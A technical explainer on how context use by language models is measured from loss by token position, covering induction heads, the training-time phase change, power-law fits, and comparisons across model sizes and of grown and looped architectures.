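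Kapl and colleagues found a real case like model C. Their largest comparison includes an ordinary 36-layer transformer and a looped one, which has 28 distinct layers but reaches the same depth by running eight of them twice. The looped model's loss falls more between early and late positions, but it is still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the 4,096-token context. They also trained a grown model, which starts with four layers and reaches 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. Its loss is higher than the ordinary model's up to about position 1,000 and lower after that. When the score compares positions 50 and 500, the grown model looks like C, with a better score but worse predictions. If the later position is 4,000 instead, it looks like a model that uses long contexts better, and its average loss over the whole context is lower than the ordinary model's.

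#### Removing parts of a model can raise its score

Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads from their small models one at a time. In the attention-only models, removing induction heads lowered the score, as they expected, but removing most of the other heads raised it.

Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens in two ways, from what it learned in training or from the context. For example, the intact model has learned the phrase "New York", so its loss on "York" after "New" might be 0.3 nats early in a document and 0.2 later on. Removing a head that helped it complete common phrases might raise the early loss to 2.0. The later loss might rise only to 0.8, because "New York" has often appeared already and an induction head can copy it. The model has become worse at both positions, but this token's contribution to G has risen from 0.1 to 1.2.

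Removing a part of the model raises G if it increases loss more at the early position than at the late one. It lowers G if loss increases more at the late position, as we would expect from removing a head that retrieves distant text. If loss increases equally at both positions, G doesn't change, however large the increase.

That last case can seriously mislead. Kapl and colleagues compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about what task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They disabled 9% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured the damage at each position. Disabling function-vector heads hurt early predictions more, and the damage then largely levelled off. The damage from disabling induction heads kept growing with position. In the ordinary transformer, function-vector heads remained more important even for late tokens, yet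 disabling induction heads lowered G more. Someone looking only at G would wrongly conclude that induction heads matter more at position 500.

The finding that induction heads lower the loss on late tokens in small models still holds. But a rise in G after an intervention isn't evidence of better context use until someone has checked the earlier and later losses separately.

### Slopes and fitted curves

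Positions 50 and 500 are a convention, and a different choice can give a very different number. Suppose a model's loss follows a power law that levels off at a constant:

L(i) = L∞ + A × i^(−β)

L∞ is the loss the curve approaches as context grows, A sets the size of the part of the loss that context can remove, and β sets how quickly that part shrinks. With L∞ = 2.4, A = 5 and β = 0.6, the losses are as follows.

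| Position | Loss | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.30 | |
| 50 | 2.88 | 1.43 |
| 500 | 2.52 | 0.36 |
| 5,000 | 2.43 | 0.09 |

Each tenfold increase in context removes about three-quarters of the remaining loss above 2.4. The same model therefore scores 1.43, 0.36 or 0.09, depending on which tenfold increase we choose.

The choice of positions can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a second model has A = 2 and β = 0.3, so its loss falls more slowly but for longer. Its loss falls by 0.31 nats between positions 50 and 500, compared with 0.36 for the first model, and by 0.15 between 500 and 5,000, compared with 0.09. Neither comparison depends on L∞, because the constant cancels when we subtract. This is the same problem we saw with models A and B, since two curves with the same A and β get the same score no matter how far apart they are.

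#### The slope at each position

Plotting the slope of the curve at every position, as Olsson and colleagues do in their heatmap, avoids the need to pick two positions. They use the natural logarithm of position, which makes sense because ten more tokens lengthen a context of 20 by half but a context of 2,000 by only 0.5%. For the curve in the table, the slope is −0.29 at position 50 and −0.07 at position 500. A G of 0.4 between these positions corresponds to an average slope of −0.17, or a fall of 0.12 nats per doubling of the context.

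Unlike G, the slope of the loss shows where in the context the gain occurs. But like G, it combines two components, here the slope of the entropy and the slope of the excess loss, which add up to it. A model that is unusually bad at early positions will have a steep curve just after them.

The slope is also noisier. Between positions 50 and 55, the loss in the example falls by 0.027 nats, which would be too small to distinguish from noise when comparing two single positions, even with 10,000 documents. Slopes are usable only when averaged over wide windows or measured between positions that differ by at least a factor of two.

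#### Fitting the whole curve

The other option is to fit the power law and report A, β and L∞. Shi and colleagues found that a curve of this form approximates the losses of well-trained language models on web text and several other collections. The fit uses the loss at every position, which reduces noise, and it separates the level of the curve from its shape.

Different parameters can give almost the same curve over the measured range of positions. With L∞ = 2.3, A = 3 and β = 0.42, the loss is again 2.88 at position 50 and 2.52 at position 500. Between those positions the two curves never differ by more than 0.02 nats, which would be hard to notice in practice. At position 5,000 they differ by 0.05 nats, and in the limit by 0.1. So a fitted L∞ is an extrapolation, and reading it as the true entropy of English would be a mistake. Fitted exponents are also hard to compare unless the fits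 use the same range of positions and treat the constant in the same way.

With those precautions, the exponent probably depends more on the text than on the model. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted power laws to the early part of their curves, with exponents of about 0.33 on the synthetic stories and 0.27 on Wikipedia articles. On each dataset, models of different designs had similar exponents. An earlier estimate, mostly from news articles and based on compression instead of language models, was 0.23. If well-trained models of different kinds have similar exponents on the same text, a steeper curve for one model on a different dataset isn't evidence that it uses context better.

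### Why loss falls with position at all

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that, in a good enough model, loss falls with context position simply because the model was trained to predict the next token. Training pushes the loss at each position towards the entropy of the next token given the tokens before it. In stationary text, that entropy never rises as the context grows, and it falls wherever the added tokens help predict the next one. A model whose loss is close to this minimum must therefore show the same fall.

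They tested this on artificial sequences simple enough to calculate the entropy exactly. When every token was an independent toss of the same biased coin, earlier tosses didn't help predict the next one, so the entropy curve was flat. When the only rule was that a 1 could never follow another 1, the entropy fell after a single token and then stayed level. In another sequence, the entropy took exactly five tokens to reach its minimum. In each case, a small transformer's loss approached the calculated curve as training went on.

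Natural text has no such short memory. Part of the reason is that a training set is a mixture of sources. One document is a recipe in Spanish, another is a legal judgment, and nothing tells the model in advance which it is about to read. Let P(c) be the share of documents from source c. The best possible prediction is then a weighted average of what each source would produce next:

P(next | context) = the sum, over sources c, of P(c | context) × P(next | context, c)

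By Bayes' rule, the weight P(c | context) is proportional to P(c) times the probability that source c would have produced the context so far. As the context grows, sources that fit it badly lose weight. A model that minimizes its loss has to match the predictions these weights give, so in effect it has to infer which source produced the text.

#### A bag of coins

The simplest version with a full solution uses a bag of coins in which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally common. Each sequence comes from drawing one coin and tossing it repeatedly. The predictor has the distribution of biases in the bag, but not the bias of the drawn coin.

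After n tosses with k heads, the formula gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss is heads. That is 1/2 before the first toss, 2/3 after a single head, and 5/6 after nine heads in ten tosses. Averaged over all the coins in the bag, every number of heads from 0 to n is equally likely, so the expected loss after n tosses is

(1/(n + 1)) × the sum, from k = 0 to n, of B((k + 1)/(n + 2))

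where B(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. As n grows, this approaches the average of B over all biases, which is exactly 0.5 nats. A predictor that knew each coin's bias would have this loss from the start.

After n tosses, for large n, the expected loss exceeds 0.5 nats by about 1/(2n), so doubling the number of tosses halves the excess. This is because the error in the estimated bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the extra loss from a small error is proportional to the square of that error. The expected loss is 0.69 nats before the first toss, 0.54 after ten tosses and 0.505 after a hundred. Transformers that Riechers and colleagues trained on such sequences followed the predicted power law when the bag held many different coins.

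This example also shows that G can depend on what else was in the training data. On a fair coin, the same predictor has a loss of 0.69 nats before the first toss, which is already the minimum. Its loss rises to 0.75 after one toss, because the predictor now favours the side that came up, and only later falls back towards 0.69. A second predictor, trained only on fair coins, has a loss of 0.69 at every position. Measured from the second toss onwards, G is positive for the first predictor and zero for the second, because only the first has to infer the coin's bias from the tosses.

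The same should hold for text. A model trained only on legal judgments doesn't need any tokens to recognize one, so on a test set of judgments it may well have a lower early loss and a smaller G than a general model. Ranking the two by G would then put the specialist lower because it predicts the early tokens better. Loss can also increase with context on a narrow set of unusual documents, as it does at first on a fair coin, even for a model that is ideal for its training data.

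#### How much of the fall this explains

Riechers and colleagues suggest that a reader of real text resolves a hierarchy of uncertainties, from language to genre to author to attitude. Some end abruptly, as when the first few words show that a document is in Spanish, while others fade slowly, as uncertainty about a coin's bias does over many flips. Many slow ones together would produce the long, gradual decline in loss that researchers see in language models.

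A rival explanation is that language is nested, with clauses inside sentences and sentences inside arguments, and that nested structure can produce a power law even with a single source. Riechers and colleagues accept this as a second cause. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) favours the mixture explanation. It attributes the slow fall in loss at long context lengths to remaining uncertainty about which grammar produced the text, and derives a formula for the curve on that basis. But it assumes that more context makes little difference once the grammar is known, so the formula can't show that nested structure is unimportant.

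### Context use and learning algorithms

A positive G on stationary text, like a falling curve on rolled text, is good evidence that the model uses its context, unless the model handles early positions badly for some unrelated reason. Riechers and colleagues saw a small case of this. Their transformers failed to fit the first few positions of the coin sequences until the researchers added a special token to mark the beginning.

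Loss curves alone don't show how a model uses the context. In another experiment, Riechers and colleagues mixed two artificial sources made mostly of filler words. "Mr." always preceded "Dursley" in one source and "Wonka" in the other, so a model has to guess the first name in a sequence but can predict every later one with certainty. A two-layer transformer can do this with induction heads. They also trained a recurrent network, which can't form induction heads because it reads one token at a time and keeps only a running summary. The two networks' final loss curves were very similar.

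A falling curve also doesn't show that the model runs a general learning algorithm. To predict the coins as well as possible, a network needs to keep two counts, k and n, and compute (k + 1)/(n + 2). It is fair to call this learning the coin's bias, since the estimate improves with every toss. But a network that had memorized the right answer for each pair of counts up to n = 100 would have the same loss at those positions. The two networks would differ only on longer sequences, which the memorized answers don't cover.

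Testing a model on sources that it never saw in training is more informative. Kapl and colleagues did this with small artificial languages, each defined by a machine with 4 to 12 states that determines which symbols may follow which. The test languages were absent from the training data, so memorizing the training languages would not have been enough. Both the grown and the looped models predicted the test languages more accurately than an ordinary transformer. But all the languages came from the same generator, so a model could do well by learning what they have in common and narrowing down which one it is reading.

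## How the surface changes during training

Early in training, a language model predicts token 500 only slightly better than token 50. Then, within a short stretch of training, the gap in loss between the two positions roughly triples and stops growing. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change, and it is the best-known change in the loss surface during training.

### The phase change

The study covered 34 transformers, each trained once. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, six were full-scale models with between 13 million and 13 billion parameters, and the rest were variants of the small ones. In standard models with at least two layers, the token-loss difference, G, started below 0.15 nats, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. For the full-scale models, this rise came only 1–2% of the way through training. In standard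 one-layer models, G never rose much.

The jump doesn't depend on choosing positions 50 and 500. The paper's heatmap of slopes changes in the same window, when loss starts to improve well past token 50.

The change shows even in the ordinary training loss. A training curve normally flattens steadily, but here the loss briefly falls faster than it did just before, which leaves a bump. Learning a skill like arithmetic would affect too few tokens to show up in this average, so a bump means that predictions changed on a large share of the text. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, most of the changes were on repeated tokens. For example, the loss on the last token of "The Dursleys" dropped sharply during the same period in which induction heads formed.

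In its details of the small models, the paper puts their phase change earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The difference matters because the training schedule was also changing. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and at about 5 billion the researchers reduced weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights. The earlier window overlaps with the rise in learning rate, and the later window ends at about the point where weight decay was reduced. But neither change can explain the jump alone, since the small one-layer models followed the same schedule and showed no jump.

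The models trained on a given dataset all read the same text in the same order, so an odd stretch of text could have caused the phase change in all of them at the same time. Olsson and colleagues saw the same change in another set of small models trained only on books. This makes the explanation unlikely, though changing the model itself gives better evidence.

### Moving the phase change

An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing a query from the current token with a key from that earlier token. For an induction head to work, the key at "Dursley" must contain information about the "Mrs" before it, and in a standard transformer only a head in an earlier layer can supply that information.

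Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by mixing each key with the one before it:

new key at j = a × (key at j) + (1 − a) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of a, between 0 and 1. With these "smeared keys", a single layer can do what an induction head does. The researchers trained one-layer and two-layer models with this one change. G now rose in the one-layer models, and in the two-layer models it rose earlier than before.

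The text and the schedule were the same as in the standard models, so neither can explain why the jump moved. This is good evidence that copying causes the rise in G in small models. It's weaker evidence about large models because they have many more heads, and the paper's leading alternative explanation is that other combinations of heads form in the same window and together contribute more than copying does.

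G stays flat for the remaining 98% of training, but the model could still replace one way of using its context with another during that time, because such a change might not affect G.

### What comes before copying

Hoogland and colleagues followed one small model in more detail. It had two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, and they trained it on part of the Pile, a public text collection. They tracked both G and the local learning coefficient, a measure of the loss landscape around the current weights.

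The coefficient, λ, is defined using the region of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the current loss. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. In a model with only two weights, if the loss is shaped like a round bowl, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss depends on only one of the weights, the bowl becomes a trough and the area is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. A lower coefficient means there are more ways to change the weights without affecting the loss, so the coefficient can also measure the model's complexity.

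The researchers put a stage boundary wherever the coefficient levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Training steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
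| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, and G rises |

They found no significant change in a fifth stage, which ran to the end of training.

At the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible from the current token alone. A model that predicts only from the current token gains nothing from a longer context, so its row of the loss surface is flat on rolled text. Learning short phrases lowers the loss from the third or fourth position onwards, but by about as much at position 50 as at position 500. The losses at those two positions diverge only in the last stage in the table. G therefore doesn't measure most of what the model learns before it starts copying, but a plot of the whole surface would show that learning at the earliest positions.

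Some of the preparation for the copying circuit doesn't show on the loss surface. The heads that later formed the circuit began to connect in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed.

Four of the stages appeared in all five training runs, which used different random seeds. But the stage boundaries depend partly on choices such as how much to smooth the curve, and the match between geometry and behaviour is only a correlation. Hoogland and colleagues call their results case studies and don't claim that other transformers go through the same stages. They also can't fully explain why the coefficient fell during the third stage, when the model was forming new heads and might be expected to become more complex.

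#### A second model, trained on number sequences

They also trained a transformer on sequences of numerical examples. Each sequence had its own hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict each output from its input and the earlier examples. Squared error replaced token loss. Over the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to answer zero, the best guess without context. It then started learning to use the examples, but at first its predictions improved early in the sequence and got worse late in it. A score that subtracts late loss from early loss, such as G, would therefore have fallen just as the model was starting to learn from context.

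After 40,000 steps, the model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse at learning from context when the inputs were unusually large. A surface measured only on typical sequences would not show this decline.

### What sets the timing

The phase change comes after different amounts of text in different models. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found that the in-context learning scores of one-layer and two-layer versions of GPT-2 began to separate after 32 to 64 million tokens. In Pythia, a family of public models with many saved checkpoints, the score rose most between 1 and 2 billion tokens. In both cases, the change coincided with the formation of induction heads.

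With Nathan Schneider, they then looked for the cause of this spread in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained small models on a billion tokens of web text, varying the number of sequences the model reads before each weight update (the batch size, B) and the length of those sequences (the context size, C). They dated the start of the transition from the heads themselves, by fitting straight segments to the curve of the best head's score and taking the first bend. The number of training tokens at that point was close to

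N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates. With batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, as in Pythia, it gives 820 million tokens but only 390 updates. Larger batches therefore put the transition after fewer updates but more tokens, so two runs that differ only in batch size can show different timing whether the horizontal axis counts updates or tokens.

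The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed points for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. But the formula is inaccurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which trained on about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per update. It predicts their transition at about 370 million tokens, well before the earlier of the two reported windows. Their learning rate was still rising at that point, which may have delayed the change. Their contexts were also four times longer than the longest in the main experiments behind the formula. Longer contexts put more distracting text between a token and its earlier occurrence, which can make copying harder to learn.

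#### Repeated pairs of tokens

Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. They never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues also varied the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens, while holding batch and context size constant. More repetition made the heads stronger and the rise steeper, but had no significant effect on when the rise started. No induction heads formed when only 30% of sequences had a repeated pair.

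One study trained 60 models on artificial text with realistic token-pair statistics to separate the effects of two properties of repetition. Frequency was the share of tokens that had already appeared in the sequence with another token after them. Reliability was how often the same token followed again. At a frequency of 10%, induction heads formed once reliability reached 30%. At a reliability of 10%, where copying the earlier continuation would be wrong 90% of the time, they never formed, even when 90% of tokens were repeats.

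With the context size fixed at 1,024, raising the batch size moved the transition to an earlier update. But the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose at larger sizes, so an earlier transition doesn't mean better training.

### A horizon that grows with training data

Late columns also fall for reasons other than copying. In a theory by Cagnetta and colleagues, a model gradually learns to use text from further back because it needs more data to detect weaker patterns. The theory starts from the correlation between tokens *n* places apart, meaning how much one token changes the chances of another appearing *n* places later. In natural text, this correlation weakens with distance, roughly as n^(−β). A sample of P training tokens estimates it with noise proportional to 1/√P.

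A model can learn to use a token *n* places back only if the correlation stands out from the noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to 1/√P, up to a constant, gives the greatest useful distance, or horizon:

n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The measured β was 0.88 for a set of synthetic children's stories and 0.94 for Wikipedia articles, so doubling the data lengthens the horizon by a little under 50%.

The second step turns the horizon into a loss. A model with a horizon of 30 tokens can at best reach the entropy of the next token given the last 30. This entropy approaches its limit as n^(−γ), where γ is the exponent of the fitted loss curves (about 0.33 for the stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia). Substituting the horizon for *n* gives

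loss above the limit ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

This scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as training grows, has an exponent derived entirely from statistics of the text. The exponent is 0.185 for the stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia, so ten times as much data should remove about 35% of the remaining loss on the stories and 28% on Wikipedia. The slopes of the measured loss curves agreed with both predictions.

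This kind of learning makes the columns of the loss surface separate one after another. The losses at positions 50 and 100 stay nearly equal until the horizon passes 50, and then the loss at position 100 falls below the loss at position 50. The theory also predicts that the columns have the same shape. When Cagnetta and colleagues multiplied each loss by n^γ and divided the amount of data by n^(2β), the curves for different positions nearly coincided. This is a stricter test than matching one slope, because the same two exponents have to align every column.

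The theory may not fully apply to a loss surface, because the researchers trained a separate model for each amount of data, while the rows of a loss surface come from one run. In a run without repeated text, the number of tokens read so far plays a similar role to the amount of data, but the learning rate changes during the run. Kaplan and colleagues' early plot, in which a model learned short-range patterns first, is at least consistent with the theory. The horizons in the researchers' experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of everything within its horizon, which the researchers checked directly only for contexts of up to 12 tokens.

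A horizon growing at this rate would grow too slowly to explain the phase change. Between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it would grow from, say, 50 tokens to about 74, and it would need some 58 times as much data to grow from 50 to 500. G would rise slowly over that whole period instead of jumping. The difference is probably because the theory is about correlations between particular tokens, while an induction head applies one rule to any token. Once the model has learned the rule, it can use it across the whole context.

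### Smooth averages, sudden steps

Each cell of the surface averages over thousands of tokens, so a smooth column can hide many small jumps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and followed the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. The loss on a token typically stayed high for a while, dropped over a fairly short period, and then stayed low. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each one:

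loss at step s ≈ final loss + D × [1 − σ(r × (s − τ))]

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. D is the size of the drop, r is its sharpness, and τ is the token's learning time, the step at the middle of the drop.

When the researchers aligned the tokens' loss curves by learning time, the drops looked much alike. The tokens differed mainly in when their loss dropped. Learning times followed a power law, with many early in training and fewer and fewer later on. At any step, the average loss falls at a rate set by how many tokens are in the middle of their drop, and the researchers could still reproduce that rate when they gave every token the same typical drop. The same held when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model, in more than 110 runs altogether.

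Fitting an S-curve to a noisy line will always produce a learning time, so the fit alone doesn't prove that learning happens in steps. Wang and colleagues use the curve to find the main drop in loss and don't claim that it describes the learning exactly. Two other results make the learning times more convincing. The loss on the same token dropped at a similar time in runs with different random seeds. And when they trained a smaller model on more of the passages containing tokens it was due to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800, its validation loss fell 11% faster.

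Averaging helps explain why most new abilities don't visibly change the surface. If the loss on one token in a thousand drops from 4 nats to 1, the average falls by 0.003 nats. A phase change happens when the loss on many tokens drops at nearly the same training step. Smaller groups can drop together without producing a visible bend, so a smooth column is poor evidence that the model learned nothing suddenly. Splitting the tokens in each column into those that complete a repeated pair and those that don't would make a change in copying much easier to see.

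Models get worse at predicting some tokens during training, so Wang and colleagues let their curves rise as well as fall, and call the rises forgetting-like. But a rise doesn't always mean the model has lost an ability. For example, "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict during the phase change because the model had learned to expect the earlier phrase "Mrs Dursley" to repeat.

### What a later decline would look like

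A model can also learn to use its context and later stop using it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan et al., 2023) showed this with pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labeled pictures, followed by a ninth that the model had to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the context or memorize it.

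To see whether the model was learning from the context or recalling memorized labels, the researchers tested it on sequences with randomly assigned labels, where memorization doesn't help and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then declined, while the training loss continued to fall. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the ability to learn from context had seemed permanent. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

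They attribute the decline to the two strategies competing for capacity in the model. Widening the model slowed the decline, while adding layers had no consistent effect. They suggest that the model eventually relies on memorized labels because attention never picks out the matching picture perfectly, so memorization can reach a slightly lower loss. A penalty on large weights, at least at moderate strengths, prevented the decline for as long as they trained the model.

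On a loss surface, a fall in G can mean two very different things. Suppose G falls from 0.4 nats to 0.2.

| | Loss at 50 | Loss at 500 | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| After, case 1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| After, case 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

In case 1 the model has become better at both positions, perhaps because it knows more and needs the context less. In case 2 it has become worse at predicting late tokens, which is much stronger evidence that it has lost some ability to use context. But the kind of fading that Singh and colleagues found could look like case 1, because the model had come to rely on memory and its predictions on familiar material were still improving. To tell whether a model in case 1 has lost some ability to use context, one needs text where memory can't help, such as a random sequence of tokens repeated once.

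#### Does this happen in language models?

Singh and colleagues didn't test large language models, and they noted that nobody had yet documented in-context learning fading in them. Natural text has properties that may delay the fading. In-context learning lasted longer when the training data had more kinds of character, and when a few kinds were common and many were rare, as with words. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that it persisted when the example in the context matched the one the model had to label. A repeated word in a document is an exact match of this kind, which may help copying survive.

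There is some evidence of fading on natural text. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) examined checkpoints of BERT-style models, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. When a word itself gave no clue to its part of speech, the models' ability to infer it from context fell to chance after fairly few training steps. This ability declined far more slowly when the models could also draw on knowledge of the word.

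*ICLEval* (2024) tested copying in checkpoints of three public language models with between 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Copying from plain text reached its best level before 10 billion training tokens and remained stable to the end of training. On structured text with similar-looking entries as distractors, copying did not peak until 419 billion tokens. A model can therefore improve at harder kinds of copying long after the phase change, while G on ordinary text stays flat.

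### Reading the training axis

The table lists shapes to look for on a surface measured with the same texts at every checkpoint.

| Shape | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rows are flat after the first few positions | The model uses only the current token or short phrases | Compare its predictions with counts of token pairs |
| Late columns drop together, within about a doubling of training tokens | Copying | See whether loss on repeated random sequences drops at the same time |
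| Rows flatten at a position that moves outwards slowly | Growing horizon | See whether each column starts to pull ahead later than the one before it |
| All columns bend at the same step | A change in learning rate, weight decay or training data | Compare the step with the training schedule, and with other runs that share it |
| G falls | More knowledge, or less use of context | Plot the two losses separately and test on text that memory can't help with |

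Olsson and colleagues' reduction in weight decay is a good example of the fourth shape. It slightly bent every small model's loss curve at the same step, including those of the one-layer models. A change in training data can be harder to recognize because it needn't affect all positions equally. If developers add more code towards the end of training, and the test documents include code with many repeated names, loss may drop most in the late columns, and the drop may look like a second phase change. Running the same checkpoints on plain prose would show whether the drop is specific to code.

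Checkpoints that start too late or are too far apart can miss any of these shapes. Aoyama and colleagues found that Pythia was the only public model family with checkpoints early enough for studying induction heads. The earliest OLMo checkpoint, for example, had already been trained on 4 billion tokens and was probably past the transition.

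## Comparing models by size and architecture

The token-loss difference between positions 50 and 500, a measure of context use, is nearly the same for a tiny model and one a thousand times larger. After the phase change, it is about 0.4 nats at every size that Olsson and colleagues tested, from two-layer models up to 13 billion parameters. They list this among the stranger observations in their paper.

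### Why size barely changes the score

The researchers tested whether the choice of positions 50 and 500 explained the similar scores. They used the last token of the 8,192-token context as the late position and tried a range of early ones. The scores still differed only slightly between models, and for some early positions the smaller models did slightly better.

The larger models predicted tokens better at every position. They gained most of their lead within the first ten tokens and then roughly kept it, so their loss curves are nearly parallel to those of the smaller models after that.

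| Position | Small model | Large model | Large model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Both models score 0.4 between positions 50 and 500, but the large one typically gives the correct token three times as much probability. The large model has no advantage on the first token, which has no context before it, because a small model can also learn how common each token is. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss improved steadily with model size on every token except the first.

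The score must therefore differ across model sizes for at least some choices of early position. Between positions 1 and 500, the loss falls by 4.0 nats for the small model and 5.1 for the large one. The large model's whole lead looks like better use of context if we start at the first token, but almost none of it does if we start at token 50. Olsson and colleagues found that models of different sizes gain about the same amount from context after the opening tokens.

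A formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the score leaves out. They found that the average loss of a transformer with N parameters, trained on plenty of text, is close to

(8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The formula gives a loss of 3.3 nats for 13 million parameters and just under 2.0 for 13 billion, the sizes of the smallest and largest of Olsson and colleagues' full-scale models. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the formula comes from different training text and from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Still, the two models' average losses probably differ by more than a nat, even though their token-loss differences are almost the same.

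Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to loss against position and found larger exponents for larger models, which they took as a sign that larger models recognize patterns more quickly. This finding is compatible with the constant score, because two models with the same token-loss difference can have different exponents. The fitted curves include the opening tokens, where loss falls further in large models than in small ones. A power law also describes proportional changes, and a fall of 0.4 nats is 10% of the small model's loss at position 50 but 14% of the large model's.

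#### Explaining the constant

Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models gain more from the first few tokens, partly because they have learned more about the world and rely less on context. After the first sentence of an encyclopedia article about Vienna, a large model might already assign high probability to "Danube" and "Habsburg", while a small one might do so only after the article has mentioned them. Consistent with this explanation, the small models' loss falls slightly faster than the large models' around token 100, possibly because the small models are getting easy information from the context that the large ones already had.

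They add that the remaining 0.4 nats is probably harder for a large model to gain because it starts from a lower loss. That is plausible, but they had no separate way to measure how hard a given reduction is. The explanation also works only if two opposite effects, larger models' better use of context and their lesser need for it, cancel almost exactly across a thousandfold range of sizes. They said it makes the result "strange" rather than "shocking", and they still found the result mysterious.

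Alternatively, G may mostly reflect the test text. Nobody can directly check whether each model's excess loss is about the same at positions 50 and 500, but if it is, G roughly equals the difference in the text's entropy between those positions, which doesn't depend on the model.

The score can also change during training. In Kapl and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter comparison, it declined in all three models because predictions early in the context improved more than later ones. The regular checkpoints start at about 4.7 billion tokens, so this decline probably comes after the phase change. Kapl and colleagues used different training data and tested on long educational web pages, and either difference might explain why their curves weren't flat like those of 2022. A model can therefore score higher than another only because it has had less training.

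Anyone could test whether the constant holds for much larger models by measuring the score on a large open-weight model, but no one seems to have published it for a model above 13 billion parameters. Kapl and colleagues' models can't show whether it holds even at small sizes, because they also differ in training data, tokenizer and amount of training. Their ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 419 billion tokens and their 3-billion-parameter model on only 100 billion, and the smaller one does better on standard benchmarks.

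### Why training context matters

Loss on the opening tokens depends on training context length as well as model size. Kaplan and colleagues' models trained on eight-token contexts had lower loss on these tokens than even their largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts. A smaller model can therefore outperform a larger one on the tokens where large models gain most of their lead.

Token-loss differences are harder to compare between models with different training contexts, because a model trained on shorter sequences can have a smaller difference simply by predicting early tokens better.

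Lin and colleagues trained models on contexts of several lengths and also found that longer training contexts made short-context predictions worse. They call this a known effect. Kaplan and colleagues attributed it to limited capacity, but Lin and colleagues suggest that it comes from less varied training batches. Each batch holds a fixed number of tokens, so longer sequences mean fewer documents per batch. The first explanation would call for a larger model and the second for larger or more varied batches, though both could be true.

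### Grown and looped models

Kapl and colleagues compared architectures on the same training text. At the largest size, they trained an ordinary, a grown and a looped transformer on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. All three finished models run 36 layers for each prediction, but the looped model has about 2.45 billion parameters instead of 3 billion because it reuses some of its layers. The grown model took an estimated 26% less computation to train because it had fewer layers for much of the training.

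Compared with the ordinary model, both models have the largest excess loss over the first eight tokens. The gap then narrows, but only the grown model reaches a lower loss than the ordinary model, near position 1,000.

| | Ordinary | Grown | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss after position 50 | – | Larger than ordinary | Larger than ordinary |
| Loss at the end of the context | – | Lower than ordinary | Higher than ordinary |
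| Maths word problems | – | Better than ordinary | Better than ordinary |
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 61.3% | 62.9% | 60.5% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 39.2% | 39.3% | 38.3% |

The evidence that the grown model uses context better is fairly good, because it predicts better late in the context as well as improving more. The evidence for the looped model is weaker. Like the invented model C, it has more room to improve because it starts with a higher loss, and it never reaches the ordinary model's loss. The multiple-choice averages rank the three models in the same order as their loss at the end of the context. The MMLU scores do too, but the grown model's lead there is about a tenth of a point, well within the error from sampling the questions.

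Kapl and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, with zero, one, two, four or eight worked examples before each problem. An answer counted only if the final number was exactly right. The grown and looped models both beat the ordinary model at every number of examples. The grown model's advantage widened with more examples, reaching around 7% at eight, while the looped model's advantage had almost disappeared by then.

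Both models were already ahead with no examples, so part of their advantage can't come from learning from examples. A gap that widens as examples are added is better evidence of such learning, and only the grown model shows one. Looped models may be better at working through a calculation for some other reason. On another set of tasks, the grown model did better at both multiple-choice questions and written answers, while the looped model's advantage was mostly in written answers.

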